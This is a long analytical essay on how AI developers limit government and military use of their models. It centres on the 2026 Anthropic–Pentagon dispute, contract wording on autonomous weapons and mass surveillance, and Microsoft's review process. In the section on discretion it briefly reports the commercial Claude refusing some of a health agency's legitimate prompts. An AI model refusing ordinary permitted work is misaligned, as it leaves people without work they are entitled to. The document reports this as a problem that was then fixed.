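# Published usage rules or case-by-case approval: how AI developers should set limits for government and military customers

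## How AI developers came to supply governments, and what a usage policy is

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI train large language models and sell access to them. These general-purpose models learn patterns from huge collections of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The buyers include banks, schools and hospitals and, since about 2024, armed forces and intelligence agencies. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of its model, Claude, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

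An AI developer can judge requests from government and military customers one at a time, write limits in advance, or accept any use the law permits and leave the judging to the government's lawyers. For years, contract drafters handled this choice. It became a public dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed over it. The Department of Defense has used that name since September 2025, though most people still call it the Pentagon.

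### How a model reaches a military user

Intelligence analysts usually reach an AI model through other companies rather than the developer's own website. The developer trains the model, a cloud provider runs it in data centers that the government has approved, and a contractor called an integrator builds it into the software the analysts already use. Secret work has to be done on a classified network, cut off from the public internet.

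A partnership that Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 includes every link of the chain. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defense contracts, built Claude into its AI Platform, so an analyst would use the model through a Palantir product. Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud and the software service that ran the model. The system ran in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, a Pentagon security grade that, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), covers classified material up to one level below top secret. The companies advertised it for sifting large volumes of data, spotting patterns and reviewing documents.

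Government customers get access to models for unclassified work by a different route. Anthropic obtained approval for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers rent models, at the highest security grades for unclassified government data. The Pentagon also provides access through its own channels. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) mentions an Army workspace that runs on a product named Ask Sage, a data platform named Advana, and the Maven Smart System. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. Some contractors also use Claude to make products for government buyers, who may never use the model directly. These last two facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District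 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed the quarrel, and neither side disputed them.

The court found that, on the Department's systems, Anthropic's part ends when it hands the model to the Department or the main contractor. The companies that agreed to Anthropic's usage terms were the platform partners, so on this route a restriction has to pass through at least one other company's agreements before it reaches the user.

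### The public policy, the customer's policy and the contract

A usage policy is the developer's statement of what customers may and may not do with its model. Most people who have seen one have seen a public version, such as Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. It covers anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, expressly including customers who come through cloud providers and the end users of other companies' software. It forbids using the products to design weapons or to write software for targeting and fire control. It also forbids tracking a person's location, communications or associations without consent, and lists facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management" as examples. Taken literally, these rules would prohibit much of an army's routine work.

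A clause near the top of the same page allows Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, provided Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The result is a customer-specific policy. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, describes a "government-specific addendum" that lets agencies analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the civilian policy does not permit. By January 2026, according to the court order, the version for the Department's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that pick and attack targets without human oversight.

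A usage policy binds a customer because the customer has signed an agreement that includes it. The parties can sign a different agreement that changes or removes the policy.

Confusing the three documents quickly leads to mistakes. The Congressional Research Service observed that Anthropic's usage policy bars the use of its models to design weapons or incite violence, yet Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Whether that use broke a rule depends on the customer-specific terms, which govern the military's use instead of the public policy. This is awkward because outsiders know those terms mostly from descriptions in court papers.

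### Three ways to set the limits

Suppose an intelligence agency has bought a file of phone locations for an American city from a data broker. An officer at the agency wants an AI model to list the phones that visited a certain foreign consulate last month. Many of the phones belong to Americans.

Under case-by-case approval, the developer decides on that request when it comes in. Someone at the company asks whose phones these are and what the list is for, then approves or refuses it. The company can fit its answer to the facts, so it might approve a search for one suspected spy but refuse a sweep of everyone who applied for a visa. But the officer can't know the answer beforehand, and a colleague with a similar case next month may get a different one.

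Under written restrictions, the developer forbids certain kinds of use in advance. If the terms ban mass surveillance of Americans, the officer can read them and need not call anybody, though it may still be unclear whether watching one building for a month counts as "mass" surveillance. The developer can also allow a use that a restriction would otherwise forbid, either by writing an exception into the terms or by granting one on request. An exception granted on request is case-by-case approval for that one use.

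Under "any lawful use" terms, the officer takes the question to the agency's own lawyers. If they conclude that the purchase and the search are legal, the work goes ahead. The developer has no part in the decision and will probably never hear about it.

Real terms combine published rules with case-by-case approval. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company weighs before it loosens the rules for an agency: whether the models suit the proposed work, what legal authority the agency has, how willing it is to keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces. Anthropic therefore has plenty of discretion over which customers get looser rules, but once an agency has its terms, the text is fixed and the agency does not have to ask again before each job.

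### From bans to negotiated terms, 2018 to 2025

Google's weapons pledge began as a concession to its staff. The company had developed AI for the Pentagon's Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage. In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published AI principles that included the pledge.

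Google's AI principles listed "AI applications we will not pursue", including weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge was a written, public restriction, but CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not specified how anyone would hold the company to it. The pledge also might not have stopped Project Maven, since Google had maintained that its software for recognizing objects in drone video was "non-offensive".

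Google removed the list from its AI principles on February 4, 2025. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) compared the page with earlier screenshots and found the whole passage gone. To explain the change, Google's blog post *Responsible AI* cited global competition for AI leadership and a belief that democracies should lead. The company would now stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess "specific work" by asking whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The 2018 principles had already applied that test to technologies with a material risk of harm, alongside a flat ban on weapons. The new version kept the test but dropped the ban, which moved Google from a written restriction toward judging projects one by one. *In its fight with the Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reported that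 by December 2025 the Department had announced it would deploy Google's Gemini model.

OpenAI had changed its own usage policy a year earlier. Until January 10, 2024, the policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version kept a rule against using the service to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example, but dropped the words "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first reported the change. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, told the outlet that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon research agency DARPA, and that the update would provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". Felix declined to say whether the harm rule covered all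 military use.

Critics thought the change made the policy less clear. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that the old text plainly ruled out military work, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law, and much weapons work is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new text left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as no one could say it was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. Both readings of the text seem right. It is less clear how much protection the old ban gave. The Intercept had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and some custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform suggested that US military personnel were already using the technology for paperwork.

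Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military usage policies. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she recalls that the company prohibited all military use in 2021 and that the policy that replaced this ban in 2024 gave few specifics. She argues more broadly that developers keep these policies vague, and change them often, because vagueness preserves their leaders' options. She presents this as opinion and draws only on public reporting, but the changes at Google and OpenAI fit her account reasonably well.

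In 2024, Anthropic instead kept its public bans and wrote exceptions for a few government customers. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that "carefully selected" agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking, uncovering covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or giving early warning of military activity. Its other restrictions would remain, including those on censorship, designing or using weapons, and "malicious cyber operations". The terms of January 2026 permit offensive cyber operations, so either Anthropic loosened the rule in between or it does not count a state's authorized cyberattack as malicious. The public documents don't settle which, and a reader who relied on the 2024 announcement could easily have misjudged whether Anthropic would permit such operations.

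### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though actual spending could be far lower. The companies were to help build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little prompting. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement, under which it would work with the Defense Department to find promising uses and build prototypes tuned on the department's data.

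The announcement did not mention usage restrictions. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon also did not specify which missions the work would support. It had earlier mentioned intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. The award was Anthropic's first direct agreement with that office, after earlier deployments through contractors.

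Anthropic had a head start over the other three. According to its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it was the first developer of frontier models, the most capable kind, to put them on the government's classified networks. Its March 2026 complaint, relying on press reports, still described Claude as the only frontier model there. But by May 1 the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to use xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini and the models of six other companies in classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

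### The 2026 dispute in outline

In the fall of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a term allowing all lawful uses. A January 2026 memo then made that term standard in the Department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier's products from certain government systems on security grounds. Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and that the designation challenged there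 was also unlawful. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation made under a different law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) describes that ruling as a victory for the Pentagon.

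## Case-by-case approval: how a developer decides single requests

The officer with the file of phone locations now needs an answer from the developer. Someone there has to learn enough about the search to judge it, and reply while the answer is still useful. AI developers have published very little about how they would do this for a military customer. Microsoft, which has reviewed risky uses of its own AI systems since 2019, has described a comparable process in more detail.

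### How Microsoft reviews sensitive uses

At Microsoft, the team building or deploying a system starts the review, not the customer. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team must submit the system if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict people's human rights. Software that decides who gets medical care first would qualify, as would cameras in a public square that might keep people from assembling there.

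The case goes to a group in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists engineers, lawyers, social scientists and people with experience in international relations among the group's members. Specialists in human rights, privacy and security from elsewhere in the company advise them through a Sensitive Uses Panel. The reviewers assess the risks with the product team and then set requirements for that system, which often go beyond the rules for all of Microsoft's AI.

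One case was Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. The main worry was that the model would write something the radiologist's findings didn't support. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team left the tool off until a radiologist asked for a draft, and no draft could enter a patient's record until the radiologist had approved it. The team then ran a private trial covering 40,000 reports by more than 100 radiologists, with two rounds of interviews and three site visits. Microsoft doesn't say how long this took, but these steps can't be done quickly.

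Microsoft has received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, or nearly two per working day. Nearly 30% of that year's cases involved custom systems for particular customers, the category closest to a government request. Healthcare and life sciences made up nearly 21% of those custom cases and financial services 10%, but Microsoft gave no figure for defense.

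These figures count submissions, so an outsider can't use them to work out how often reviewers say no. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* mentions the company's claim that it declined to build or deploy certain applications. When Microsoft deploys AI applications from other companies, it bars uses on a restricted list without review and reviews only the sensitive ones. Teams must record the remaining risks and why they went ahead despite them, but Microsoft keeps these records internal, apart from a handful of published case studies.

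A request from an armed force would be harder to handle at nearly every step. The officer making it would probably have to go through an integrator such as Palantir. The facts might be secret, and the record of the decision probably would be too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the company could lawfully receive some secrets. But a clearance doesn't entitle its holder to the details of every operation. A developer that approved single operations would also have to start a new review for each one, whereas Microsoft reviews a product before release.

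### The missile exchange of December 4, 2025

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of its AI work in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's contract had 25 pages of terms listing things he could not do, including planning missile strikes and other attacks that use physical force. He set out to renegotiate and spent about three months presenting scenarios to the company.

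In one scenario, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while the soldiers are asleep, and only a laser directed by AI can stop them. Michael said Anthropic agreed to an exception for this case. In a second scenario, hypersonic missiles are approaching and the military has 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human operator. He said Anthropic's people answered that this might be an exception too, "but just call me every time something happens".

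Anthropic denies this. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, where people familiar with the administration attributed the answer to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said that every version of Anthropic's proposed contract language would allow missile defense. A person familiar with the talks similarly said in *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense* that the company agreed during the December negotiations to let the government use its models for missile and cyber defense.

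The Pentagon's side has told the story in several ways. A defense official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* said the meeting was in January and the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile. The official summed up Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out". Such a missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so a phone call is conceivable. Michael told the story differently on a podcast in March. In the remarks quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said Anthropic granted an exception when he gave the example of a hypersonic missile. He complained that he couldn't keep collecting exceptions, because he couldn't predict what the military would use AI for over the next 20 years.

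The phone call later became part of the government's reason for excluding the company. In a memo of March 2, 2026, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but he gave no basis for the claim. In a court declaration three weeks later, he traced it to the December 4 meeting, where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of their red lines. In its August 2026 order, the U.S. District Court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from its usage policies, but it did not decide who had said what at the meeting.

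Somebody at Anthropic probably did mention calling. Michael repeated the claim in a court filing, and he says 20 people could confirm it. It is much less likely that the company required a call before each missile interception, since its drafts reportedly allowed missile defense outright. Perhaps Amodei was talking about unforeseen cases, and Michael thought he meant missiles too. That would fit most of what both sides have said, though no public document proves it.

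The misunderstanding, if it was one, was still unresolved on February 15, more than ten weeks after the meeting, when Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". Internal Tech Emails reproduces the opening of that message in *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*.

### When an exception needs a phone call

It matters a lot whether Anthropic offered to write the missile exception into the contract or to consider it on request. If a contract bans the use of a model in autonomous weapons, the drafters could leave the ban as it is, add "except to intercept incoming missiles", or add "unless the developer agrees".

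An air defense officer can tell from the plain ban that the answer is no, and from the missile exception that it is yes. If the contract says "unless the developer agrees", she can't tell from the text, because the clause settles only who has to ask. Whether any autonomous weapon is allowed, including one that shoots down missiles, then depends on what someone at the developer thinks at the time, so the clause amounts to case-by-case approval even though it is part of a written restriction.

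Vague wording can have the same effect. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official complained that Anthropic's two remaining restrictions had a lot of gray area around them, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to negotiate individual uses with the company. If the developer has the last word on what counts as "mass" surveillance, an officer with a borderline search also has to call the developer.

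So Michael had a point if Anthropic offered only a phone call. "An approval role" would then fairly describe the company's position on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, though not on military operations in general. His memo went further and called the restrictive terms themselves an "operational veto", which seems wrong. When the parties agree on a restriction in advance, nobody at the developer decides anything on the day of the operation. The Department may find the restriction foolish or dangerous, but it can plan around it or buy from somebody else.

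### Ninety seconds

In Michael's scenario, the crew has 90 seconds to get permission and fire. Anthropic has no published procedure for such a call, so the times here are optimistic guesses. The crew might need 15 seconds to realize that the contract requires permission and to place the call, 20 to reach someone on a secure line who has the authority to decide, 20 to explain the situation, 20 to get a decision, and 10 for the answer to be passed back. That makes 85 seconds, which leaves 5 to tell the warhead from the decoys, choose a weapon and fire. This estimate also assumes that the person with the authority is awake and can answer the call immediately.

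If a developer already knows it will always approve a certain kind of request, requiring a call for approval only adds delay. For example, nobody at Anthropic would refuse to let the military shoot down a missile aimed at an American city.

But the crew would not have to wait. The U.S. District Court found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Department were purely contractual. The company could not see how the Department used the model, and it could not change the model or shut it off after delivery. A crew that fired without calling would at worst cause a breach of contract. If the model refused the task because of its training, a phone call wouldn't help, since Anthropic would have to train a replacement.

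Uncertainty about permission does its real harm years before an interception, during design. Michael's example came from Golden Dome, the planned missile shield that would put some of its weapons in space. Engineers designing such a system have to decide whether to build it around a particular model, and they won't want one whose developer might object later. But they have plenty of time to ask at that stage, so even a review of several months would do no harm. The developer could review the whole interception system once, as Microsoft reviews a product, and give an answer that covers every later interception.

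Michael made a stronger argument when he told Pirate Wires, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department." If only one in a thousand of those people had a question for the developer each year, the developer would receive 3,000 requests, more than six times Microsoft's recent caseload. An anonymous Pentagon official made the same complaint to Albergotti: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

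The number of requests would depend on how much the developer forbids. Twenty-five pages of prohibitions could easily produce thousands. By early 2026 Anthropic had cut its list to two prohibitions, and most of the Department's work with a language model, such as summarizing reports or writing software, involves neither. The number of requests would still grow as the military used AI more in weapons, which Michael said he was planning.

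### The questions about the Venezuela raid

The Pentagon's other main example of interference was a question Anthropic asked after the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive contacted someone at Palantir, whose software had brought Claude into the operation. A senior official told Axios that the executive asked whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". A Palantir executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon.

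Michael took the question as a threat. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was trying to get classified information and hinting that it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail that would block a future operation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026), the Pentagon grew concerned that the company did not support its aims. Anthropic denied having expressed disapproval. It told Axios that it had not discussed particular operations with the Department, and that it had held only "routine discussions on strictly technical matters" with partners.

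This is weak evidence for either side. The story went from the Anthropic executive to reporters through Palantir and then the Pentagon, and the officials described the tone of the question without quoting it. The U.S. District Court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, about law and morality, or about something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the government did not dispute this. Michael's own memo called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, so it had not needed Anthropic's approval.

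Amodei's public statement of February 26 therefore holds up fairly well. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The court record contains no case in which the company refused an individual military request. The statement is also compatible with part of Michael's story about the missiles. If Amodei did offer to take calls about exceptions, he was offering to loosen a restriction ad hoc rather than impose one, although the military would have been just as dependent on the answer.

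A developer that wants to judge military uses one at a time has to learn about each use, and the episode shows how hard that can be. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so it could only find out by asking, and the Pentagon treated one question about a finished operation as a sign of disloyalty. It is unlikely to have welcomed a list of questions before the operation. Case-by-case approval only works if the customer shares the facts, but armed forces are often most secretive about the operations that most need a second opinion.

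### Starlink near Crimea

SpaceX once decided a single military request during an operation. In September 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which did not work near the Crimean coast. Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, to extend the coverage, and he refused.

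According to Walter Isaacson, Musk declined to turn on coverage for the Ukrainians in an area that had none. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson wrote that Musk feared Russia would answer with nuclear weapons and had discussed the danger with the Russian ambassador to the United States. Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk had first said that Musk told engineers to switch off coverage the Ukrainians already had, but Isaacson later corrected this.

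Musk may have been right about the danger, but the way he made the decision is hard to defend. The request came when the attack was already under way. He answered it alone, without a published standard that Ukraine could have read beforehand, and part of his information came from a diplomat of Russia, the country under attack. Most of the public learned of the decision a year later from a biography. After the story broke, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, said the military could not depend on commercial systems in wartime without some assurance that they would be available.

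Michael had much the same fear about the Venezuela questions, that a supplier would back out in the middle of an operation. But SpaceX ran its network and could choose where it worked, while Anthropic had handed over its model and could not shut it off. A developer that runs the model on its own servers for a government customer is closer to SpaceX's position, because its refusal would take effect at once.

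### What discretion is good for, and what it costs

There is still a good argument for letting someone decide each case, because people who write rules can't foresee everything and the details sometimes change the answer. Microsoft describes its sensitive cases as "fact-intensive". For example, when a team wanted to give the Copilot assistant a voice, reviewers and testers examined whether it might imitate a real person's voice. The team then added a filter that blocks any speech straying too far from the voices on offer, a safeguard that a general rule against harmful products would not have specified.

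Discretion can also allow harmless uses that a badly written rule would forbid. Michael's own stories are good evidence of this. A ban on autonomous weapons covers the laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones, though hardly anyone would want to forbid it. Anthropic's negotiators apparently had not thought of that case, and they made an exception when Michael described it.

This kind of correction takes time. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and the U.S. District Court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But in the emails between Amodei and Michael, which began that December, the problem was still only "almost resolved". A health agency can often wait that long, but an officer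 whose suspect is about to leave the country can't.

Similar requests may also get different answers. Anthropic's published criteria for loosening its rules include how willing an agency is to keep talking to the company. That is reasonable to want from a customer, but two agencies with the same proposal could get different terms because one gets on better with Anthropic. Microsoft reduces this problem by turning what its reviewers learn into early guidance, as it did in 2024 for audio systems, image editing and AI agents, so that later teams don't depend entirely on who reviews them. A developer could do the same with military requests if it were free to describe them. When the requests are secret, neither the next officer nor anyone checking the developer's consistency can read the earlier decisions. Outsiders know as much as they do about the Anthropic talks largely because a lawsuit made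 the emails public at the end of June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*).

Case-by-case approval also makes government pressure harder to resist. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department, and he threatened to exclude the company if it did not accept all lawful uses. Amodei also had to consider his own engineers, some of whom, according to Axios, were uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all. Written restrictions didn't spare him this pressure, but the dispute was over two restrictions that the public knew about, and he had weeks to consider his answer. If Anthropic had decided each request as it came, the Pentagon could have applied the same pressure in a private phone call about one urgent operation, with lives and a $200 million agreement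 at stake. Few executives would refuse under those conditions, and the government could personally blame any who did.

Microsoft's panel spreads responsibility, so a product team can't get its way by wearing down one person. However, convening a panel takes longer than reaching a chief executive by phone. The delay matters little for a weapon still in design, but there would be no time to convene a panel during an attack.

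## Written restrictions: how they are drafted and when they cost less than case-by-case approval

Lawyers can debate the wording of a written restriction for months before anyone urgently needs an answer. An officer who needs one later only has to read the restriction, though how much she learns from it depends on how it was drafted.

### The parts of a restriction

Here is an invented clause that a developer might put in a contract with an intelligence agency: "The customer may not use the model to track the locations of more than 1,000 Americans in any 30-day period, except under a court order."

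The clause forbids tracking Americans' locations, with a threshold of 1,000 people in 30 days and an exception for court orders. Both "track" and "Americans" need definitions. "Americans" could mean citizens, everyone living in the country, or "U.S. persons", a term in US surveillance law that includes permanent residents and many American companies. The clause also doesn't specify who interprets it. In practice the officer or her agency's lawyers will, and the developer may disagree with them later.

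Suppose the officer's file of phone locations covers two million phones, and her list of visitors to the consulate would include 300 Americans. She is well under the threshold if "track" means producing a record of where someone has been, but if it means searching through someone's location data, she exceeds the threshold as soon as she runs the search. Both readings are reasonable, and one more sentence defining the word would have made clear which one applies.

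A numerical threshold is clear, but the agency could get around it by listing 900 Americans this month and another 900 next month. "Mass" is harder to get around but also harder to apply. Other thresholds depend on the user's intent. The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes a term in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon that bars the Department from "intentionally" using the company's systems to spy on Americans at home. The officer could truthfully say that she was looking for foreign spies and the Americans happened to be in the file. The same deal kept OpenAI's services away from the Department's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency. That limit is much easier to apply because it depends on who the user is and doesn't require a definition of surveillance.

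Anthropic's public usage policy shows how much can depend on who interprets the rules. Until November 2026 it allowed the company to suspend a customer "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the current version replaces this with "if we suspect that you may have violated" it. The company also gave itself milder responses, such as a warning. Anthropic interprets the policy under both versions, but now it can act when it is less sure. An advertising agency can probably accept that, but an armed force is unlikely to accept a supplier that could cut it off on suspicion. Its contract therefore needs different wording on this point, even where the forbidden acts are the same.

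### Anthropic's two restrictions

The wording of Anthropic's limits on the Department of War varies by source. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them restrictions on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote of "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic's appeals court filing, describes a ban on using Claude "in connection with" either activity.

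These phrases don't mean the same thing. A ban on domestic surveillance protects a French student in Ohio but not an American living in Paris, while a ban on surveillance of Americans does the opposite. Use "in connection with" autonomous warfare could include summarizing repair logs for a fleet of autonomous drones, even if the model has no part in operating weapons. If the two sides had different phrases in mind, they could have agreed on the principle and still fought over specific cases.

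Amodei did define one of the terms, fully autonomous weapons, as those that select and engage (attack) targets automatically and "take humans out of the loop entirely". Because of the word "entirely", a weapon is only partially autonomous if an operator approves its targets, even 200 of them at one per second. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine. The Department's terms also permitted offensive cyber operations, so an analyst could use Claude to help break into a foreign army's network.

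Anthropic set the weapons limit because the models make mistakes. Amodei wrote that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and the company added in its brief that an error could kill American service members or civilians. Amodei also thought the weapons would lack the judgment of trained troops, but he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. He offered to work with the Department on making the models more reliable, but according to his statement, the Department had not accepted.

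One reason for the surveillance limit is a gap in the law that lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but a capable model can combine millions of them into a picture of each person's life, for everyone at once. The other reason is technical. Anthropic argued in the negotiations that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

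Better engineering could remove the worries about reliability and collecting too much, but it would make the gap in the law worse because a better model can piece together more about people. The two restrictions should therefore end under different conditions. The weapons ban could end when a model passes an agreed trial, and the surveillance ban could end when Congress regulates the purchase of personal data. Amodei's statement didn't specify a trial or say what law would be enough.

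Amodei told the Department in January 2026 that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not criticizing how the military runs its operations. This is a good argument for the restriction on weapons, though the Department also tests each model before using it. It is a weaker argument for the restriction on buying location data. Anthropic knows what its model can do with the data, but whether the government should be allowed to do it is a political question, on which an AI developer has no special expertise.

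### The charge that policies are vague by design

Shoker accused AI developers, including Anthropic and her former employer, OpenAI, of keeping their military policies vague on purpose. She was troubled that Amodei seemed willing to supply fully autonomous weapons once the technology improved, and she warned that companies could later change their current commitments based on criteria that outsiders can't see.

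Shoker also offers a more innocent explanation for some of the vagueness. Governments and experts don't agree on what "human in the loop", "human supervision" or "meaningful human control" requires in practice, and armed forces are still working out how to test for problems such as operators who trust the machine too much. Even the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A company lawyer who uses any of these phrases makes the rule ambiguous, but isn't necessarily planning to exploit the ambiguity.

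Developers' written restrictions differ in what they cover and how specific they are. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the public terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as of November 2025. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms had provisions against developing weapons, and only theirs covered surveillance and law enforcement extensively. Google had one clause about monitoring people without their consent. Anthropic's terms were the longest and most specific, though the researchers complained that such terms are often both highly specific and vague.

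These terms were for the general public, so they show little about what Google or xAI agreed with the Pentagon. But a company that wants to keep its options open can leave weapons out of its terms. This works better than a vague ban, because critics can quote even a vague ban. Anthropic, which wrote the most extensive terms, had the most public dispute.

Shoker is probably right that vagueness suits executives, and her years at OpenAI give her view some weight. However, nobody can prove intent from the text of a policy. It is easier to check whether two careful readers would agree on how a restriction applies to a real case, and Shoker offers a good case to test.

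### A drone swarm under three wordings

In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's open-source models were part of a Pentagon trial to build drone swarms. According to Shoker's account of the report, the model turned spoken orders into digital commands. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the use would have to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker argues that this assurance meant little because the policy can be read in several ways.

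If a commander says, "Search the ridge and destroy any rocket launchers," the model turns the order into instructions the drones' software can carry out.

If a policy forbids using the model to "develop weapons", an engineer who asked the model to write flight software for the swarm would clearly break it. The commander probably doesn't, because she is only using a weapon that someone has already developed. The contractor that put the model into the swarm is harder to judge. It has developed a weapon with the model as one of its parts, unless the model counts as a separate tool, like the commander's microphone. Shoker points to this ambiguity. Changing the wording to "develop or use weapons" would cover the commander as well.

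After its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI said its technology may not be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems". A model that only relays a commander's words to a drone swarm doesn't direct the swarm, just as an interpreter who repeats a general's orders doesn't direct the army. But the commander's order leaves a lot open, such as which drone searches which slope, and a model that fills in those details is directing the drones in the ordinary sense of the word. Even then, the swarm might not count as autonomous if a person has to confirm every strike. Shoker's guess is that OpenAI will accept its models as parts of autonomous weapons and look for a permitted role within them, and the wording leaves room for that.

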